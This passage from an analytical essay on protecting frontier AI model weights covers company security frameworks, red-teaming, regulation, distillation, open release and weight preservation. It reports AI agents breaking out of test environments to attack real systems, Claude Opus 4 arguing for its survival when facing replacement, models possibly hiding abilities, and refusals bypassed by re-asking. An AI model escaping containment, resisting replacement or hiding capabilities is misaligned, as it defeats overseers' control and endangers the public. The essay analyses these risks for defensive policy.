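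The definition still matters, because a company can meet the standard by widening the group that the standard ignores, without improving anything. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying the company in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 0.7% for 75 people and 22% for 2,500. Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month it declared the standard in force.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

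The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". A High model needs security controls that OpenAI describes in general terms, without using RAND's levels. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt development until it had worked out what safeguards the model needs. On paper, this commitment is stricter than any Anthropic now makes.

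OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than that developer's.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The company adds that some safeguards lose much of their value if other developers don't adopt them.

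Anthropic and Google DeepMind both name roughly SL4 as the right level for automated AI research, but neither has promised to reach it unilaterally. All three companies make part of their protection depend on what competitors do. That makes sense for each company, but it means one careless developer can loosen the others' commitments. None of the three requires its defences to stop a stronger attacker each year.

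### Hired attackers

A developer can test its defences by paying skilled people to attack them, a practice called red-teaming. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a specification for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective steps in AI security. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming. The ranking is still plausible, because a red team can use current techniques even if the written standard is years old.

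A red team that breaks in shows that a developer has not reached SL5, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the developer has reached it. If ten red-team campaigns in a row fail, the true chance that such a campaign succeeds could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for ten quiet years. Nor can any company hire a red team equal to the attackers SL5 is meant to stop, who have the equivalent of a thousand experts and a billion dollars.

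Testers can learn more from each exercise by attacking the layers separately. They might start one test with a stolen password and another with control of a server. If each of three layers withstands 30 attacks, each probably fails less than 10% of the time. An attack that had to defeat all three would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts, if the layers fail independently and real thieves use methods similar to the testers'.

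AI may make it practical to repeat such tests after every change. In October Anthropic described an automated red-teaming system that tried to get past the company's filters against biological weapons. It matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. Stealing weights is a different task, but the Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can do much of that too. Thieves will have similar systems, so a developer that tests only once a year will fall behind them.

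### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors full time at nuclear power plants, usually at least two at each site. They can walk in unannounced, read the records and watch the night shift. The Commission moves them after at most seven years so they don't grow too close to plant staff. It can also order a reactor to shut down.

An inspector of this kind at an AI developer could notice staff becoming gradually less careful, which a yearly audit misses. At Y-12, an inspector who lived nearby and worked at the site every day would have had six months to ask about the broken camera.

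Inspectors too can get used to danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. The damage had built up over several years while federal inspectors were on site.

Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and is due to publish by 15 December 2026 a proposal on how governments could support them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If evaluators can only write reports, the company decides whether to act on them.

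Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with the company that invited them. The evaluation group METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. METR had seen non-public material. Nobody has published a comparable outside review of how well a developer protects its weights.

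Each inspector is also one more insider, but most of an inspector's work needs access only to logs, staff and buildings, which a developer can give without giving access to the weights.

### Sharing incidents and deterring states

Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance. Suppose thieves try the same new technique on ten developers, all vulnerable to it, and each developer has an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing. If any developer that notices warns the others, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that all ten will learn of the technique.

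One AI company's disclosure of a security incident can lead another to find incidents of its own. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real computer systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic traced the internet access to a wrong setting in a test environment run by another company.

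Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic might have found them eventually, but the timing strongly suggests that a competitor's bad news prompted the search. Flying became safer in the same way, with one company's disclosure prompting others to look for similar failures, and this depends on companies being willing to admit embarrassing failures.

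The experts' first priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Deterrence reduces the number of serious attempts, and halving that number lowers the risk as much as halving each attempt's chance of success. It also helps protect targets that are hard to secure, such as a careless competitor.

But a government can punish a theft only if somebody detects and traces it. Past efforts at deterrence are not encouraging, since the group that Google blames for its 2009 break-in was still active in 2023. Deterrence might work better for a frontier model if the threatened response were much larger, but the attacker would also have more to gain from stealing something so valuable. The strength of the threat can change with each government, so it is a poor basis for a steady decline in the yearly probability.

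### What a developer must do by law

In the United States most federal measures are voluntary, including *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft guide that Guo and Tomlinson (2026) wrote for the standards agency NIST. The public could comment on it until 25 September. The guide compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for threats that the existing guidance misses. It covers only the computing environment. A related project covers fences, buildings, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff.

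The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before the standards are settled. The accord's effect on weight theft depends largely on whether the standards cover it and whether anyone revises them later.

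California has a binding law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and review it at least once a year. The plan must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with a modest plan. A theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, and by then a report is too late to help other developers.

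The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the largest general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

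A voluntary code explains how to comply. Developers who sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must reassess their safety framework at least once a year and report a serious security breach, such as a theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

Unlike the other measures, the EU's duty can become stricter over time because it requires "adequate" protection. As attackers improve, protection that was adequate in 2026 will stop being adequate, and the Commission can demand more without a new law. The Commission could also interpret the word loosely. The law applies less fully to models that a company has not put on the market. After AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, some lawyers argued that the law did not cover such testing because of an exemption for research, as The Next Web reported in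 *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

| Measure | Binding on developers? | What could raise protection each year |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard | No | Later versions of the draft |
| Anthropic's policy and roadmap | No, the company can rewrite them | New goals, matching a competitor's better methods |
| NIST draft | No | Later guidance |
| White House accord | No | Auditors, if the standards they apply get stricter |
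| California's SB 53 | Yes | The developer's yearly review of its own plan |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | A stricter reading of "adequate" |

Neither of the two binding measures sets a specific level of protection, and the only detailed description of SL5 is not binding. No measure in the table requires developers to pass a red-team exercise that gets harder each year, with inspectors checking that they fix the weaknesses it finds. A regulator could add this requirement to combine legal force with a specific standard.

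### Secrecy and power

Strong security would keep the most capable AI systems under guard and limit access to a small group of vetted people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such exclusive access is dangerous. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. A leader with sole control of very capable AI might not need them. If the government supplies the vetting and the guards, it also gains influence over who may work on the models and how the models are used.

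Developers can protect weights without hiding what a model can do. A company could publish test results, describe how it uses its internal models and admit outside evaluators while keeping the weights file secure. Good security also makes it harder for one person to take over a model or secretly alter its training. Anthropic's recommendations for automated AI research would restrict everyone's access, "up to and including the company's CEO". Threshold sharing could enforce such a limit by giving some of the keys to outsiders.

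These answers work better against a power-hungry executive than against a power-hungry state. A government that grants clearances can withdraw them from evaluators it dislikes, and it can classify their findings. It would help to divide the work, so that a government could check employees' backgrounds while inspectors answered to a court, a legislature or several countries at once. Those inspectors would need a legal right to publish what they learned about a model's abilities and uses.

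The other objection is that security slows research. Engineers in a weight enclave must wait for approval of their code, and a network without internet access cuts them off from everyday tools. Many researchers at American developers are foreign citizens, and the SL5 task force has not yet worked out how to screen them to an equivalent standard. If only one developer accepts these restrictions, it may lose its lead to a competitor.

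Part of the burden is avoidable, because most experiments don't need the most dangerous weights and can run outside the enclave. Anthropic built a prototype to measure the rest but has not published the result. Even a large burden would be easier to bear if competitors bore it too, which is the best argument for putting the requirement in law. A national law would not bind developers abroad, and an international agreement would need a way to check compliance without giving inspectors a chance to steal other countries' models.

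## Old models, extra copies and rivals who catch up

Even if every model becomes harder to steal each year, the total risk can rise because developers keep making more models worth stealing. Suppose five developers each produce one dangerous model a year, and each model stays dangerous for three years. After three years, there are always 15 dangerous models. If each has an independent 0.2% chance per year of catastrophic access, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3% a year.

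| | Each model dangerous for 1 year | For 3 years | For 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 developers | 5 models, 1.0% a year | 15 models, 3.0% | 50 models, 9.5% |
| 10 developers | 10 models, 2.0% | 30 models, 5.8% | 100 models, 18% |
| 20 developers | 20 models, 3.9% | 60 models, 11% | 200 models, 33% |

If models never stopped being dangerous, five developers would add five permanent targets every year. Suppose they also cut the risk per model by a tenth each year, starting from 0.2%. The total risk would start at 1% a year, climb to nearly 4% around the tenth year because models would accumulate faster than security improved, and then fall. The cumulative risk over fifty years would be about 62%. If models stayed dangerous for only three years and security improved at the same rate, it would be about 24%.

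The number of developers probably won't stay at five. The most advanced models keep improving, but the ability a model needs to help with a weapon stays roughly the same, so companies well behind the leaders will eventually reach it too.

The example is too simple in treating a developer's models as independent targets. If an intruder who reaches one of a developer's three models always gets the other two, the yearly chance of a theft is about 1% instead of 3%, though each theft is worse. The chance depends on how many separate places a thief could succeed in, and one model copied to many data centres can add more of those places than several models stored together.

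### When weights stop being dangerous

For a state in a technological race, a stolen model matters mostly while it leads, because last year's model adds little once anyone can download something as good. The risk from such a theft therefore largely expires by itself, and how long that takes depends on how far open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download) trail the best closed ones.

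Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four months on average between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher than the closed one. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

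The true lag is probably longer. Epoch notes that the leading companies don't always release their best models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier at hacking, down from the six to ten months it had measured in 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). By October, Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

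| Ability | Estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General, mostly public tests | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter definition |
| General, private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These estimates are similar enough to conclude that a stolen model now gives its thief less than a year's lead over the public in the abilities researchers have measured. They don't show that lead steadily growing or shrinking. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

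But a model can stop being worth stealing either because people have learned to defend against what it can do or because anyone can download an equally dangerous one. Both reduce the incentive to steal it, but only better defences reduce the danger.

The other view is therefore that a model, however old, stays dangerous until defences catch up. Hacking is the more hopeful case, since defenders can use a newer model to find and fix the flaws that an old model can find. But an old model can still break into machines that haven't received the fix. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

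Biology looks worse because no software update can protect people from a new virus. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a July 2026 statement (Anthropic) that a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas building defences would take several years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid vaccines. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models already outperform PhD-level experts on its chemistry and biology tests. Even with such a model, someone would still need a laboratory and practical skill to make a weapon.

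Old abilities also get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a given benchmark performance falls about five to ten times a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* put the fall at about 13-fold. A job that takes $100,000 of computing today would cost $800 after three years if prices fell fivefold a year, and about $45 if they fell 13-fold. An earlier Epoch AI study found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Because rates vary this much and no public benchmark covers the price of weapons work, nobody should rely on one number for it.

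As models get cheaper to run, more thieves can afford to use old weights, which weakens one argument for worrying less about them. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A group that could not have run a stolen model in the year of the theft might be able to run it, or an equivalent one, a few years later.

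Three years is therefore too long for the race between rivals and may be far too short for biological threats. The sensible way to count exposed models is to check which dangerous abilities each one has and which of those the world has since learned to withstand.

### Copying a model through its answers

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the allegations about each company in the September 2026 advisory on distillation.

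| Company | Alleged targets | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Written reasoning and training data; attacks on Claude Code | Not given |
| StepFun | Reasoning and coding ability | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

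The companies allegedly used false accounts, cloud resellers that strip out identifying details, and a grey market of proxies known as transfer stations. When a provider blocked one route, their systems automatically switched to another. The companies also asked models to write out the reasoning behind answers they had already given, to recover reasoning the provider meant to hide.

The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They wrote that the Chinese state was likely aware of the campaigns. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

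Z.AI makes GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that did best in AISI's July tests. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, judged it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. If the advisory is right, open-weight models lag closed ones by so little partly because they are trained on the closed models' answers. We can't infer from it how long the lag would be without this distillation, because these companies also do original research.

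Weight security does almost nothing to prevent distillation. A billion tokens of text is about four gigabytes, around 1/500 the size of a two-terabyte weights file. The text leaves as ordinary answers, which even a secure weight module has to let out. Keeping a model internal does help, because outsiders then can't query it and train on its answers.

Distillation also has limits. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but can't help them match or pass it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Both had an interest in the policies these arguments supported, but Amodei's claim fits the measured lag. Such a lag is little comfort when it comes to dangerous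 uses, because a weapon-maker needs only a model that is good enough.

The agencies suggested that providers identify suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers they get, without telling them. This could spoil the copied model, but The Next Web points out that any honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### Leaked methods and independent discovery

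A rival can also learn how to build an equivalent model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its weights report, covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It describes 44 attack vectors and five security levels matched to the same five classes of attacker.

Know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is small and spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. A few lines of code, an overheard conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass it on. The experts RAND consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. An egress limit that delays a theft of weights by three years won't slow the leak of a formula.

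Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people hold a complete picture. At the two highest levels, this means isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to hurt productivity more than the equivalent measures for weights, since a developer can restrict access to a file without stopping its researchers from talking to each other. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how, which would protect its current model but leave more of the knowledge needed to build the next one exposed.

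Even without leaks, other people make the same discoveries. RAND cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed performance about every eight months. If that continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $44 million in three years and $30,000 in ten, before counting cheaper chips. Ten years is a long extrapolation, and the newest abilities may not follow the old trend. Still, the trend makes it harder to keep a fixed ability secret for decades.

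Competitors already reach similar levels of ability at nearly the same time. Between 8 April and 19 May 2026, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models that scored between 155 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, where the average gap between open and closed models was 8 points. The companies did not reach this level entirely independently, since researchers change jobs and read the same papers. Still, if any one of them had lost its weights, perfect security at another would have delayed outside access to that level of ability by a few weeks at most.

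### Open release

Nobody can recall weights once they are published or stolen, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers also can't make users install a safer version. The models' trained refusals offer little protection. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Running such a model can also be very cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

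Open release lets hospitals and banks run a model without sending their data to anyone, and lets researchers study its internals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped that attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Either could be right about software, depending on how fast fixes are installed. Papadatos has the better case on biology, where there is no quick fix.

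Restricting a model for six months is still useful if defenders use that time. Uren (2026) therefore went too far when he wrote in a security newsletter in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. But he is right that the company imposing the restriction doesn't choose when it ends.

One developer's security, however good, cannot make the long-run chance of dangerous access small while other developers keep publishing equally dangerous models. Suppose a model has a 3% yearly chance of being stolen, and another developer openly releases an equally dangerous one six months later. The chance that a thief gets the first model before that release is about 1.5%. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.3% lowers this to about 0.15%, but after six months anyone can get an equally dangerous model without stealing it.

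The yearly probability could still keep falling for abilities that no open-weight model has. That requires open-weight developers not to release models with certain abilities, or to find a way to remove those abilities before release. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He accepts that the tests would have to include China to be effective, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. Current rules fall well short of this. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but apparently doesn't yet cover open-weight ones.

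### What bought time is good for

If access control only delays the spread of a dangerous ability, its value depends on the fastest remaining route to that ability. If a thief could get a model in one month and an open-weight equivalent is six months away, good security gains five months. Even better security would add nothing, so any further delay has to come from slowing the other routes. Amodei favours restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which would slow distillation, rediscovery and the training of rival open-weight models, because all three need computing power.

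The delay also has to be long enough for some particular defence to be ready.

| Time the defence takes | Time without it, if rivals are 6 months behind | If rivals are 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | None |
| 2 years | 18 months | 12 months |
| 5 years | 4½ years | 4 years |

A determined effort to fix software flaws might take months, so doubling the lag could remove the exposed period completely. This is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders would need to use it to search the most important programs with the strongest models, help maintainers with repairs and replace equipment that cannot receive updates. Project Glasswing does the searching, but about 4% of the flaws it has reported are marked as fixed, so time is currently being lost at the repair stage.

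An extra six months does little for biological defence unless the work has already started. Vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly, stocks of protective equipment, early detection of outbreaks, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA all take years to build. Governments can start before a dangerous model exists, and the sooner they do, the more a short delay helps.

### Keeping old weights

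Developers often have reasons to keep a model after they stop selling it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers need old ones to compare with new ones. The company also speculates that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. The fourth reason is safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and behaved in worrying ways when the scenario left it no other option.

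That last reason could even support preservation as a security measure, because a model that expects its developer to keep its weights has less reason to copy itself elsewhere. The mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom rejects this argument in *On model weight preservation*. He argues that a company should not have deployed a model if it has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking it. He has a point about what companies should build, but a company that already has such a model still has to decide what to do with it.

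Haggstrom's main objection is about models that turn out to be more dangerous than anyone knew. Tests before release can miss an ability, and a capable model might hide one. If Anthropic discovered after release that a model could help make biological weapons, it might need to destroy the weights in case someone stole them or the model escaped. Its promise makes no exception for this, and he thinks the company should have kept the option of destroying them.

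The number of models covered will grow quickly. Epoch AI's data list eight Claude models released between May 2025 and April 2026. At that pace the archive would gain about eighty in a decade, plus internal models. Most will never be dangerous. Once anyone can download a model that matches an old one in every dangerous ability, keeping the old one adds almost no risk. Claude Opus 3, from March 2024, has clearly reached that point. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users (Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*), so its weights are still on working servers. This is harmless for Opus 3 but would be a bad precedent for a model like Mythos 5.

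How a developer stores a dangerous model matters more than whether it keeps the model at all. In an archive of 50 such models, for example, each might carry a 0.2% yearly risk on ordinary servers and a hundredth of that on disconnected disks in separate vaults.

| What happens to the 50 models | Chance per year that someone takes at least one |
|---|---|
| They stay on servers | 9.5% |
| Offline, but each returns to a server for one month a year | 0.9% |
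| Offline all year | 0.1% |
| Deleted, with no forgotten copies | None |

In the second row, nearly all the risk comes from the month of use. Researchers who want to study an old model should therefore do so where it is stored, in a room with no network, instead of having it brought back to them. Splitting each file among several holders, for example with Shamir's method, would remove the remaining dependence on one vault and its guards.

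A promise to preserve weights for as long as the company exists doesn't cover what happens to them afterward. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for someone else to take custody until the weights are safe to release. Without such a plan, creditors could sell a failed developer's weights just as its security staff were leaving. Some people urged Anthropic to publish its retired models instead, which thezvi calls unreasonable because it would expose trade secrets. Publishing a model with dangerous abilities that no open-weight model yet has would also turn a small yearly risk of catastrophic access into a certainty.

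Deletion is the only option that ends the risk, but it is difficult. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a guide by several government agencies, tells organisations to plan for irretrievable deletion of models and keys. A developer that has always stored a model encrypted can do most of this by destroying every copy of the key, which makes even forgotten backups unreadable as long as nobody breaks the cipher. Any decrypted copy left on a researcher's disk would still be readable.

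A commenter on Haggstrom's essay proposed, as a compromise, keeping a dangerous model offline for researchers to study and setting a date for its permanent deletion. Anyone who wanted to keep the model past that date would have to argue for it. Under an open-ended promise, someone would have to argue for deleting the model, and after ten years without incident, when few people remember why it was dangerous, possibly nobody would raise the question.
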